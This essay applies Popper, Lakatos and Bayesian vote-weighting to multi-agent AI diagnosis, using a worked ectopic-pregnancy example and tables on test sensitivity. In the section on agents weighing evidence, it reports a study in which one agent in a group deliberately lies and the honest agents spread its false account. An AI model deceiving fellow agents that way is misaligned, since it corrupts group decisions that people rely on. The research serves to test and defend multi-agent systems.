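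The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how many times an effect must be reproduced to count as reproducible, and Popper answered that in some cases it need not be reproduced at all. Suppose someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. The report counts because other people can check it. Even if the birds have died by the time a sceptic arrives, the sceptic can still question witnesses and read the zoo's records. By this standard a laboratory result qualifies, since the laboratory can usually test the stored sample again. An AI agent's objection that a diagnosis "seems unlikely" does not qualify until the agent names something that another agent or a person could look up or measure.

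But checking has to stop somewhere, even though any basic statement can be tested by further statements, and those by others, without end. Popper proposed that investigators stop at statements that are especially easy to test and on which they can expect to agree. If they don't agree, they keep testing. He compared accepting such a statement to a jury's verdict. A jury follows a procedure to answer a precisely worded question of fact, and the judge applies the law to its answer. The verdict is not true merely because the jury reached it, and a court can later overturn it. Popper also noted that different rules may govern the vote, such as a simple or a qualified majority.

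Scientists therefore still rely on agreement to decide which evidence to accept. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, put this more bluntly than Popper had, describing the accepted facts as the "majority verdict of the scientists' jury". But falsification differs from a majority vote on the theory itself. Popper insisted that people settle the particular observation by agreement, and that the theory is then judged by its consequences.

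A designer could build the nine-agent system the same way. The agents would vote on whether the report is the woman's, whether it describes a blood test, and whether the result is below the cut-off. A fixed rule would then reject ectopic pregnancy or call for a second test. The agents are much less likely to get those questions wrong than the diagnosis, and five of them could no longer discard the result just because they found it unconvincing. Their answers would still be provisional, because they could all misread a badly formatted report in the same way. Popper thought the observations science rests on are provisional too, and compared them to piles driven into a swamp until they are "firm enough to carry the structure, at least for the time being".

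### Uranus, Mercury and the neutrinos that seemed faster than light

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the planet strayed over the following decades from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Under Popper's simplest rule, this failed prediction counted against the theory. Serious Science, a website of talks by academics, recounts that astronomers kept the theory and treated the discrepancy as an anomaly to explain, which the historian Thomas Kuhn later said is what scientists usually do. They used the orbit to calculate the position and mass of an unseen planet that could be pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope at the position calculated by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier and found Neptune within one degree of it. The original prediction had failed because of a false auxiliary assumption, that astronomers already knew every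 large body acting on Uranus.

Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, so the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts over the centuries. The encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* (2018) explains that Newton's theory predicts a different rotation from the one astronomers observe. The difference is about 43 arcseconds per century, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Le Verrier, who drew attention to the problem in 1859, tried what had worked for Uranus and proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun than Mercury. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they named Vulcan, for decades without success. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet, so the false premise this time was Newton's law.

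The discrepancies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury did not themselves show which one counted against Newton's theory. Le Verrier explained each by proposing an unseen planet, which was reasonable both times because it told other astronomers where to look. Only the searches distinguished the two cases, because astronomers found Neptune but never found the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Abandoning Newton's theory over Uranus would have been a false rejection, or close to one, since the theory still predicts that planet's motion extremely well. Keeping it as the exact law of gravity despite Mercury was a false acceptance that lasted more than half a century, though astronomers had no better theory.

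In a third case, the equipment was at fault. Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. If correct, the measurement was strong evidence against Einstein's special theory of relativity. It was based on more than 15,000 detected neutrinos, so chance was not a plausible explanation. The team asked other physicists to look for a mistake instead of announcing that relativity was false.

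In 1987, detectors on Earth picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before its light arrived. If they had outrun light by the proportion OPERA reported, they would have arrived roughly four years early. They had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so the comparison was not decisive, but it gave physicists good reason to suspect an auxiliary assumption first.

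OPERA repeated the measurement in the autumn of 2011 with much shorter pulses of particles, which ruled out one possible source of error. Another 20 neutrinos arrived early by about the same amount, so the effect seemed reproducible. But the second run used the same timing system, and early in 2012 the team discovered that a badly connected fibre-optic cable in that system had delayed a timing signal, making the neutrinos appear early. A clock running slightly fast had partly hidden the error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light. ICARUS, another detector under the same mountain with its own timing equipment, also found nothing unusual.

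Repetition protects against accidents that vary from one trial to the next, but not against a fault that every trial shares. Gunn and colleagues' example of contaminated pots showed that the same is true of agreement between tests. An AI system that runs one checker ten times is repeating a possible fault, as OPERA did in its second run. It needs a checker that could fail in a different way, as ICARUS provided for OPERA.

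Even independent laboratories can share a false assumption. Lakatos discusses the English chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that all atoms consist of hydrogen, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas measured the atomic weight of chlorine as about 35.5, and other chemists could reproduce the figure. The measurement was correct, but to treat it as a refutation, chemists had to assume that chlorine purified by every known chemical method was a single uniform substance. It is a mixture of two kinds of chlorine atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemical purification does not separate. Physicists later revived Prout's idea in a modified form. Chemists had discarded a largely correct hypothesis because of a reproducible effect, which was Popper's condition for falsification.

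### When protecting a hypothesis is legitimate

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who worked alongside Popper in London, took such cases as a reason to separate refutation from rejection. A contrary finding shows that something needs repair, but does not by itself justify abandoning the theory. Lakatos's rule was "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory". He argued that Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory, but scientists gave it up only because of Einstein's. If every counterexample were enough to reject a theory, none would last. Lakatos (1973) pointed out in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, that when Newton published his theory, everyone knew it could not properly explain the Moon's motion.

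Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme has a "hard core" of central claims, such as Newton's laws, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number and mass of the planets. When a prediction fails, scientists leave the core alone and change the belt. Such a change is legitimate if the new version makes predictions that neither the old version nor its rivals would have led anyone to expect, and at least some of them come true. Lakatos called a programme with this record progressive. In a degenerating programme, the changes only explain failures after the event, or the new predictions keep failing.

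Popper had a similar rule for auxiliary assumptions: scientists may add one only if it makes the theory more testable. The two men differed mainly over what to do with a theory that fails the test. It can be hard to tell whether an added assumption makes a theory more testable. Popper's example of a bad assumption was the proposal that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, which physicists had introduced to explain Michelson and Morley's result. He wrote in 1934 that it had no testable consequences of its own, but in a later note he admitted that this was a mistake and that the proposal was only less testable than Einstein's theory.

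A system designer could apply this by letting a contrary finding suspend an answer and requiring the agents who defend that answer to offer a prediction that could still fail. Suppose an agent defends a diagnosis of ectopic pregnancy against a negative hCG test by saying that the laboratory must have mixed up the samples. If so, a fresh sample should test positive, so the system should keep the diagnosis open and order the test. If the second result is also negative and the agent now blames the second laboratory, it has explained away another failure without having made a successful prediction. If it says instead that the tissue has stopped releasing hCG, as in Al-Dhaheri and Al-Kholani's case, it should also have to say what a scan or an operation would then show.

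Lakatos's method is less useful for urgent decisions. He said that a promising research programme might need decades, that a degenerating one could recover, and that his method offered no "instant rationality", but a patient who may be bleeding internally can't wait that long. His demand for a better theory may not oblige anyone, even in science, to keep a theory until they have a replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos seemed to think it reasonable to abandon Marxism, which he regarded as degenerating, even if no progressive rival existed. A stricter demand would suit diagnosis badly, because a system would have to keep ectopic pregnancy until it could prove appendicitis. An AI system can also abstain, by dropping the diagnosis and saying that it has no replacement.

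### Designing the test that separates the rivals

The contrary findings described so far were unplanned, but an older tradition holds that investigators should plan for them by choosing tests for which competing explanations predict different results. In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that someone with only one explanation comes to love it as a parent loves a child, and begins to notice the facts that suit it. His remedy was the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which the investigator develops every reasonable explanation at once and so becomes less attached to any of them.

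Chamberlin also saw that several explanations can be true together. For example, rivers, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust may all have helped to shape the basins of the North American Great Lakes. Someone who treats such joint causes as alternatives, and rejects two after finding evidence for the third, will get the wrong answer even if every observation is correct. Patients can also have two conditions at once. A system that eliminates hypotheses should therefore record whether they exclude one another.

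The American biophysicist John Platt turned the idea into a procedure in 1964 and named it strong inference. The investigator lists alternative hypotheses, devises an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and carries it out carefully enough to get a clear result. They then divide what remains into finer hypotheses and start again. Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at every fork. He also recommended that scientists who hear an experiment described silently ask themselves which hypothesis it disproves, and that they apply the same test to their own thinking. *But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?* (2016), a blog post by idiolect, takes its title from Platt's wording of the question and reproduces the passage.

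Duhem had denied that an experiment could decide between two theories in this way. Popper thought this was because Duhem expected such an experiment to prove one of the theories, whereas Popper claimed only that it could refute one. He also observed that scientists who falsify a hypothesis usually have a replacement ready, because they designed the experiment to decide between the two. The hCG test works this way for the woman in the example, because ectopic pregnancy predicts a positive result and appendicitis normally predicts a negative one.

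Elimination can be fast when every result is correct. Each yes-or-no test can at best halve the candidates, so ten tests could pick out one hypothesis from 1,024. But if each test is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and an early error puts every later test on the wrong branch. A system built on Platt's plan would eliminate a hypothesis after one contrary finding and go straight on to the next test. It should also record each rejected branch and the finding that ruled it out, so that it can go back if none of the remaining hypotheses fits.

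Platt's article had a large following in biology and some in the social sciences. Davis (2006), in an article also called *Strong Inference*, reports that it was severely criticised for presenting an idealised picture of certain fields as a model for the rest. The criticism matters here because Platt's method needs hypotheses that make sharply different predictions, and there may be none for a question such as whether a company should enter a new market.

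### Severity: could the test have found the error?

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo starts from the quality of the test. Popper had already said that scientists should prefer theories that have stood up to the severest tests, and Mayo, beginning with *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), gave severity a definition in terms of probability. A result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. For a claim $C$ that has passed a test,

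$$\text{severity} = P(\text{a result that fits } C \text{ less well} \mid C \text{ is false})$$

This requirement applies to rejections as much as to acceptances, because "this answer is wrong" is also a claim. Suppose a checker raises an objection to 90% of wrong answers and to 30% of right ones. If it raises no objection, the claim that the answer is right has passed a test with a severity of 0.9, since a wrong answer would have drawn an objection 90% of the time. If it does object, the claim that the answer is wrong has passed with a severity of only 0.7, since a right answer would have got through without an objection 70% of the time. This checker is better at clearing answers than at condemning them. A designer who gave it a veto would throw out three right answers in every ten. (Severity is not the probability that a given answer is wrong, which also depends on how many of the answers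 were wrong to begin with.)

A test can be severe about one kind of error and useless about another. OPERA's 15,000 neutrinos made chance an extremely unlikely explanation for the early arrivals, because chance would almost never produce so consistent a result. But they didn't test the cable, since a loose connection would have produced the same numbers. This is the basis of Mayo's answer to Duhem, which is that investigators can break the problem into small questions instead of judging all their assumptions at once. They can give each question, such as whether the clock is accurate or the sample is pure, a test that would probably reveal the fault if it were there.

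Under this requirement, a system can reject an answer because of a single contrary finding only after estimating how often that finding would appear if the answer were right, and checking whether anyone has tested for the most likely fault. A negative urine strip is weak grounds for rejecting an ectopic pregnancy, because the pregnancy can produce too little hCG for a strip to detect, as it did in Sheele and colleagues' patient.

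## How much contrary evidence it takes to outweigh a majority

To decide whether a negative blood test should overrule six agents, a system needs to estimate how often the test would be negative if the woman had an ectopic pregnancy and how often it would be negative if she had appendicitis. The ratio of these estimates determines how much the result should change the odds between the two diagnoses. Votes have the same kind of ratio, so the system can weigh them directly against findings.

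### Odds, likelihood ratios and the weight of a vote

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. If ectopic pregnancy has a probability of 75% and appendicitis 25%, the odds are 3 to 1. Prior odds are the odds before a new piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Bayes' theorem links the two:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(H)}{P(R)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

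Here $H$ is the hypothesis, $R$ its rival and $E$ the evidence. A finding that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. The woman's pain has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Now take a judge who is right 70% of the time, whichever diagnosis is true. This judge votes for ectopic pregnancy with probability 0.7 if the woman has one and 0.3 if she has appendicitis, so the vote multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. A second independent judge multiplies them by 2.33 again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each vote then has a weight that depends on the judge's accuracy $p$:

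$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The rule of adding up these weights comes from Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, who considered groups such as a firm's department heads, who share a goal but differ in ability. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, state its premises, which are that the judges err independently, both answers are equally likely at the start, and someone knows each judge's accuracy. Under those premises, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes, because the weighted sum picks the answer under which the observed votes are more probable.

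With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, compared with 2.20 for one who is right 90% of the time and 4.60 for one who is right 99% of the time. The 99% judge therefore outweighs five of the 70% judges but not six. If all the judges are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is already the best rule, as Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Majority Voting*. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, for independent judges not far above chance, the benefit of weighting grows with the spread of their accuracies.

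Ai and colleagues also extend the formula to questions with $K$ possible answers. If wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong options, the weight becomes $\log\frac{(K-1)p}{1-p}$. A judge who is right 40% of the time has a negative weight on a two-way question, so their vote is evidence for the other answer. On a ten-way question, a judge with the same accuracy has a weight of 1.79, about twice that of the 70% judge above.

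A finding $E$ can go into the same sum as the votes. If $E$ would be impossible under the hypothesis $H$, then $P(E \mid H)$ is zero, and the posterior odds of $H$ are zero no matter how many votes support it. A veto rule is correct in that limiting case. Otherwise, the finding has a finite weight, and enough independent votes could in principle outweigh it.

### The abdominal pain case in numbers

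The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose the patient has either ectopic pregnancy or appendicitis, but not both, and the odds are even before anyone reads the notes. Each of the nine agents is right 70% of the time, and none has seen the blood test. The test report is wrong 1% of the time, whichever condition she has. A negative report is therefore 99 times as likely with appendicitis as with ectopic pregnancy, so it divides the odds of ectopic pregnancy by 99.

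If all nine agents independently choose ectopic pregnancy, their votes give odds of $2.33^9$, about 2,050 to 1. The negative report reduces the odds to about 21 to 1, a probability of 95%, so a system that rejected the hypothesis would usually be wrong.

In the original vote of six to three, each vote for appendicitis cancels one for ectopic pregnancy, leaving ectopic pregnancy with a lead of three votes and odds of 12.7 to 1. The negative report lowers its probability to 11%. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, however, it divides the odds by only 9, and the majority stands because ectopic pregnancy is still 59% likely.

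Correlated errors change the result most. If the nine unanimous agents count as only two independent votes, they give odds of 5.4 to 1 in favor of ectopic pregnancy, and the 1% report cuts its probability to 5%.

| Vote for ectopic pregnancy | Before the test | After a negative report that is wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0, independent | 99.95% | 99.6% | 95% | 67% |
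| 6 to 3, independent | 93% | 59% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 9 to 0, worth two votes | 84% | 38% | 5% | 0.5% |

In the top row, nine independent judges who all agree are such strong evidence that even a contrary report that is wrong only once in a thousand times doesn't overturn them. A panel of language models is much closer to the bottom row. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, the odds that they were right were only 10 to 1, and a contrary report with a 1% error rate would lower the probability that they were right to 9%.

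Even a rare shared fault, like the treated clay in Gunn and colleagues' example, can greatly weaken a unanimous vote. If there is a 1% chance that something in the notes biases all nine agents towards a diagnosis of ectopic pregnancy, the odds in favour of that diagnosis fall from 2,050 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

Treating a panel as "two votes" is an approximation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source when each report alone is right 65% of the time. With no correlation between their errors, the three are worth three independent reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.70, at 0.6 they are worth 1.27, and at 1 they are copies and count as one. The formula for effective votes gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle cases, so it slightly overestimates the weight here.

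Whether to reject the diagnosis depends on how harmful each error would be, as well as on these probabilities. If wrongly dismissing an ectopic pregnancy is 20 times as bad as wrongly keeping it on the list, a system should dismiss it only when its probability is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. At 11%, the system should keep the diagnosis open and order another test, even though appendicitis is now eight times as likely.

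### Why the error rate of the report sets a cap

The 1% in the example covers everything that can go wrong between the woman's blood and the system's input, such as a swapped tube or a program that copies the wrong line of a laboratory form. These are failures of auxiliary assumptions, and they limit how much any single finding can count for. Let $m$ be the probability that a properly run test misses an ectopic pregnancy, and $e$ the probability that the report reverses the true result. Then

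$$P(\text{negative report} \mid \text{ectopic pregnancy}) = e + m(1-2e)$$

Suppose a report misstates a test's result with probability $e$, where $e$ is below one half. If the majority is right, the probability of a contrary report is still at least $e$, however good the test is. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed $(1-e)/e$, which is 99 when the report is wrong 1% of the time.

Improving the test does little once reporting errors ($e$) are the larger source of error. If the test misses one ectopic pregnancy in 1,000 and is always negative in appendicitis, a negative report has a ratio of 90. A perfect test would raise it to 99, while halving the reporting errors would raise it to 166. DNA evidence has the same limit. The chance of a coincidental match may be one in a billion, but if the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one case in 1,000, a reported match has a ratio of only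 about 1,000.

A veto rule treats the contrary report's error rate, $e$, as zero. This does little harm when the panel's agreement is weak evidence, because the report would outweigh it anyway. But when nine independent judges all agree, a veto based on a report with a 1% error rate would be wrong 95% of the times it was used.

### When the agents weigh the evidence themselves

If a designer skips the arithmetic and lets the agents reconsider after seeing the new evidence, they may give their earlier answer too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how models revise an answer when a tool, a user or another agent proposes one. Under Bayes' theorem, a model should multiply its full prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. In arithmetic problems, nine models behaved as if they had first raised their prior odds to a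 power between 0.20 and 0.65. At a power of 0.4, prior odds of 2,050 to 1 would count as only 21 to 1, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 99 would wrongly overturn the earlier answer.

The models were also more likely to accept errors they were already prone to make. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty calculator returns 137 for $4 \times 28 + 15$, which equals 127. The wrong answer has the right last digit, so a quick check won't catch it, and a model already somewhat likely to answer 137 may treat the calculator's output as confirmation. On one set of logic problems, even models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. It is therefore safer to have a program combine the odds than to rely on a model to do so, even when the model has detected the error.

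Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied how a single false report affects a group. They wrote 120 stories in which an object moves between containers and five agents each see some of the moves. The agents could work out where the object ended up only by combining what they had seen. Two agents saw the last move. In the honest version both reported it truthfully, and in the deceptive version one of them lied. The liar invented a further move, claimed to have watched for longer than it had, or presented an old message as the latest news. The agents exchanged testimony and held three rounds of discussion. Yan and colleagues then counted the votes of the four agents other than the potential liar, with three votes making a majority.

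Groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 worked through every story, with 360 runs in each version. The share of groups that reached a majority for the true location fell from 72.5% with honest witnesses to 14.2% with one liar. Majorities for the liar's location rose from 4.4% to 43.3%, and groups with no consensus rose from 22.5% to 42.2%.

The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% overstates how badly the groups reasoned. The agents knew that at most one of them was unreliable, and Yan and colleagues built the deceptive stories so that exactly two accounts fitted the testimony, one in which the liar was unreliable and one in which the honest witness to the last move was. The evidence favoured neither account, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agents were free to answer "unknown". Some of the groups without a consensus were therefore right to withhold judgement. The clear failures are the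 43% that settled on the false location.

During the discussions, the other three agents cited the two witnesses about equally often, but they adopted the liar's account at a rate of 70.7% and the honest witness's at 25.4%. By the third round, among agents relying on only one of the two accounts, the false account had passed through an average of 2.66 links of retelling and the true one through 1.33.

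A missing report did far less damage than a false one. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The remaining four agents found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness left without testifying, but in only 37 when it left after making one false statement. That was nearly as few as when the lying witness stayed to argue, so the honest agents kept the false account going without its help.

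Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events. Observers who only read the finished discussion chose the true location about as often as the participants did (32 runs versus 31) but chose the false one much less often (18 versus 51). When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90% across the whole group, but majorities for the true location fell too. The observers made the groups more cautious but did not supply the deciding fact.

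### Freeing a group from a wrong consensus

In those stories the group had no way to look up the answer. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studies a group that can look it up but whose members still copy one another. The model is a shared record with 16 slots, each holding one of two values. In an ordinary update, a program picks a slot at random, reads three randomly chosen entries and writes their majority value into the slot. In a check, it instead takes the true value from a source and writes it into a random slot.

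Suppose 14 of the 16 slots are wrong. A single check corrects one slot at most, and the next few updates will probably overwrite it. If a burst of checks brings the share of wrong slots below one half, however, the same copying starts to spread the truth. For $N$ slots, the number of checks needed to reach that point on average is

$$N \log \frac{x_0}{b}$$

where $x_0$ is the share of wrong slots at the start and $b$ is the tipping point. Here that is $16 \log(0.875/0.5)$, or about 9 checks. The logarithm appears because more and more checks land on slots that are already right.

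With nine checks, the group has only a 52% chance of ending up with the truth, because it is then near the tipping point and random variation can move it either way. A 95% chance requires 23 checks, which is more than the number of slots. Most of the extra checks are needed because copying after the checks stop can, by chance, lead the group away from the truth.

The timing of the checks also matters. If ordinary copying continues throughout and fewer than one update in nine is a check, the averaged version of the model stays near the wrong consensus, although a finite group under perfect, endless checking would eventually escape it. Gupta calculated that with 12 checks among 128 updates, an average of 30% of the slots would be wrong at the end if the checks came first, 46% if they came last and 69% if they were spread out evenly.

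An experiment with language models as the readers did not settle whether this holds in practice. With GPT-4.1 mini, 34% of the slots were wrong after early checks and 60% after evenly spread ones. With GPT-4.1 nano, early checks did slightly worse, with 51% of slots wrong against 42% for spread ones. Each model had only 18 tasks, and none of the four planned comparisons ruled out a difference of zero. When two of three reports were wrong, mini copied them in 95 of 96 trials and nano in 60.

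A different design avoids most of the problem. A program that never checks the same slot twice needs 16 checks to be certain of correcting the whole record. A program that can read the source once and write the answer into every slot needs only one, and Gupta recommends this second design wherever the system allows it. The original model runs into trouble because it treats a checked value as one more vote. If each slot also recorded how its value was obtained, a reader could give the checked entry the weight of a 99% judge, and two unchecked entries would no longer outvote it.

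### Provenance, repetition and second measurements

Recording where a claim came from (its provenance) is also the main protection against counting one report several times. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes groups of agents that read the same feed and drew the same unsupported conclusion from it. The system accepted that conclusion more than half the time, whether it took a majority vote or had a judge review the case with the original material. The paper recommends recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

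Under the strict test in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), two claims corroborate each other only if they share no original source, so ten summaries of one laboratory form would count once. A less strict method, which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) attributes to Wu, groups claims that share an origin and discounts each group by its estimated correlation.

The strict test, which counts each source only once, can discard real evidence. Two analysers that measure the same blood sample share a source, but the second still guards against a fault in the first. Shao and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring such checks by giving four models six reports from two sources, with and without an instruction to count each source only once. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved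 further from the correct probability. Their loss of accuracy almost exactly matched the error that the rule itself introduces, so their estimates without the instruction had been close to perfect. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and improved its accuracy by about as much when they were copies.

A second measurement is most useful when its errors are independent of the first's. In the abdominal pain case, two negative reports with independent 1% error rates have a combined likelihood ratio of 9,801. Even against nine independent, unanimous agents, the second report would lower the probability of ectopic pregnancy from 95% to 17%. But suppose half of each report's errors come from a fault that affects both, such as a nurse drawing blood from the wrong patient. The combined ratio is then only about 196, and the probability of ectopic pregnancy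 is still 91%. To get the full benefit of a second report, someone has to draw a new sample and check the woman's name.

### What to do when nobody knows the probabilities

Designers rarely know how accurate a system's judges are or how often a report is wrong, which is a serious objection to the whole calculation. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies have to be estimated from past performance, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula can also fail badly when there are few data. A checker that has been right 20 times out of 20 has an observed accuracy of 100% and so gets an infinite weight, which gives it a veto the designer didn't intend.

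One alternative is to weight each judge by $\hat p - \tfrac12$, where $\hat p$ is the judge's observed accuracy. This weight is never infinite, but it is too low for a very reliable judge. A judge who is right 99% of the time outweighs only two judges who are right 70% of the time, compared with five under the correct weights. A Bayesian estimate falls in between. If every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, 20 successes out of 20 give odds of 21 to 1, enough to overturn the six-to-three vote.

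Estimating accuracy without an answer key is harder. Ai and colleagues infer it from how often models agree with one another, and their methods consistently beat majority voting in their tests. The main versions of their proofs assume that, for any given correct answer, the models err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes this assumption as often implausible for language models. If models share a mistake, these methods can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. An older method of this type made Kohli's panel slightly less accurate on the main dataset.

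A designer can often decide without exact figures by working out which side of a break-even point the report's error rate falls on. The six-to-three vote gives odds of 12.7 to 1, so a contrary report makes appendicitis the more likely diagnosis if its error rate is below 7.3%. If the nine agents are worth two votes, the break-even rate is 15.5%. Someone could test the error rate by sending known positive samples to the laboratory. If the laboratory correctly identified 40 in a row, its miss rate would be below 7.3% with 95% confidence.

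For nine independent and unanimous agents, the break-even error rate is about 0.05%. Showing that a report is that reliable would take about 6,100 samples without an error, a test few designers could run. They could much more easily check whether the nine agents are independent by giving them a few hundred past cases with known diagnoses and counting how often all nine are wrong together.

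## How clinicians use findings to rule diagnoses out

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how doctors weigh contrary findings. The classic account is *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka. As the review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* explains, researchers watched physicians and students question people playing patients, and asked them to think aloud. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early in the conversation, before they had collected all the facts, then looked for findings that would confirm or refute them. Psychologists call this the hypothetico-deductive method.

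The method did not explain why some doctors are better at diagnosis than others, because medical students used it too. Better diagnosticians started from better hypotheses, and success on one case did not predict success on the next. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, concluded that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of the subject. Experienced doctors seem to recognise familiar illnesses directly and to test hypotheses deliberately only in difficult cases. In those cases the right diagnosis is often missing from the first set of hypotheses, so the doctor has to revise the set as findings come in, which becomes harder once the doctor is committed to one hypothesis.

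### The list of candidates and the order of exclusion

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. For chest pain, *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* gives acid reflux, a blood clot in the lung and a heart attack as examples. The paper adds that a diagnosis also tells people what is not causing the symptoms. For instance, a psychiatrist should check for thyroid and adrenal disorders before diagnosing depression, because these disorders can look like depression.

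Doctors narrow the list of possible diagnoses partly by noting pertinent negatives, which are findings they would expect with a diagnosis but don't see. If a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, she may well have a swollen leg and a fast pulse, so a doctor who finds neither will record that both are absent. These absences count as evidence only if the doctor checked for them. If the notes don't mention her legs, the doctor may not have examined them, and an AI system that interprets the omission as "no swelling" is adding evidence that the notes don't contain.

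In an emergency department, the order of testing depends on danger as well as probability. *How to think like an emergency care provider* describes how staff consider the worst diagnoses for each kind of complaint and exclude them first, a strategy called "rule out the worst case". Reflux may be the most likely cause of a patient's pain, but a missed heart attack could kill her. The threshold for dismissing an ectopic pregnancy in the earlier calculation was low for the same reason.

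*Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* recommends that doctors ask which diagnosis they must not miss and which finding contradicts the leading hypothesis. Doctors adopted these habits without much proof that they prevent mistakes. It adds that nobody has yet shown how much this practice, by itself, reduces diagnostic error.

### Why a negative result on a sensitive test can exclude a disease

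According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, the cycle of hypothesis and test resembles Bayes' theorem, but clinicians seldom calculate the probabilities. They use shortcuts instead. One of the best known depends on a test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

In an invented example, 1,000 people take a test with 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and 100 of them have the disease.

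| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 98 | 180 | 278 |
| Tests negative | 2 | 720 | 722 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The first column gives the test's sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, which is 98 of 100. A doctor interpreting a negative result needs the second row, which covers the 722 people who tested negative. Only two of them have the disease, so a negative result lowers the probability of disease from 10% to about 0.3%.

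Clinicians call this shortcut SnNOut: if a test is highly sensitive (Sn), a negative result (N) rules the disease out (Out). The negative blood test in the abdominal pain case is an example, because the result would very probably have been positive if the patient were ill. The counterpart for ruling a disease in is SpPIn, which uses a positive result on a highly specific test. A positive result on the blood test proves little, since 180 of the 278 people who tested positive are healthy.

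SnNOut can fail when the prior probability of disease is high. Suppose the same test goes to 1,000 people at a specialist clinic, and 900 of them have the disease. The test misses 18 of the sick and correctly clears 80 of the 100 healthy people, so 18 of the 98 negative results are wrong. A doctor who ruled out the disease after a negative result would commit a false rejection about 18% of the time, even though the test is as sensitive as before. In the earlier calculation, nine unanimous and independent agents had the same effect as the high prior here.

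Low specificity can defeat the rule as well. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is

$$LR^- = \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

The invented test's negative likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, so a negative result divides the odds of disease by 40. *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”* (Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues, 2004) examined tests that websites and a textbook had recommended for this use. One, a set of clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease, had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of only 23%. Its negative likelihood ratio was 0.07/0.23, or about 0.3, and 25% of the patients who tested negative had the disease. A test that came back positive for 93% of all people, sick or well, would be just as sensitive but would not help a doctor tell the two groups apart.

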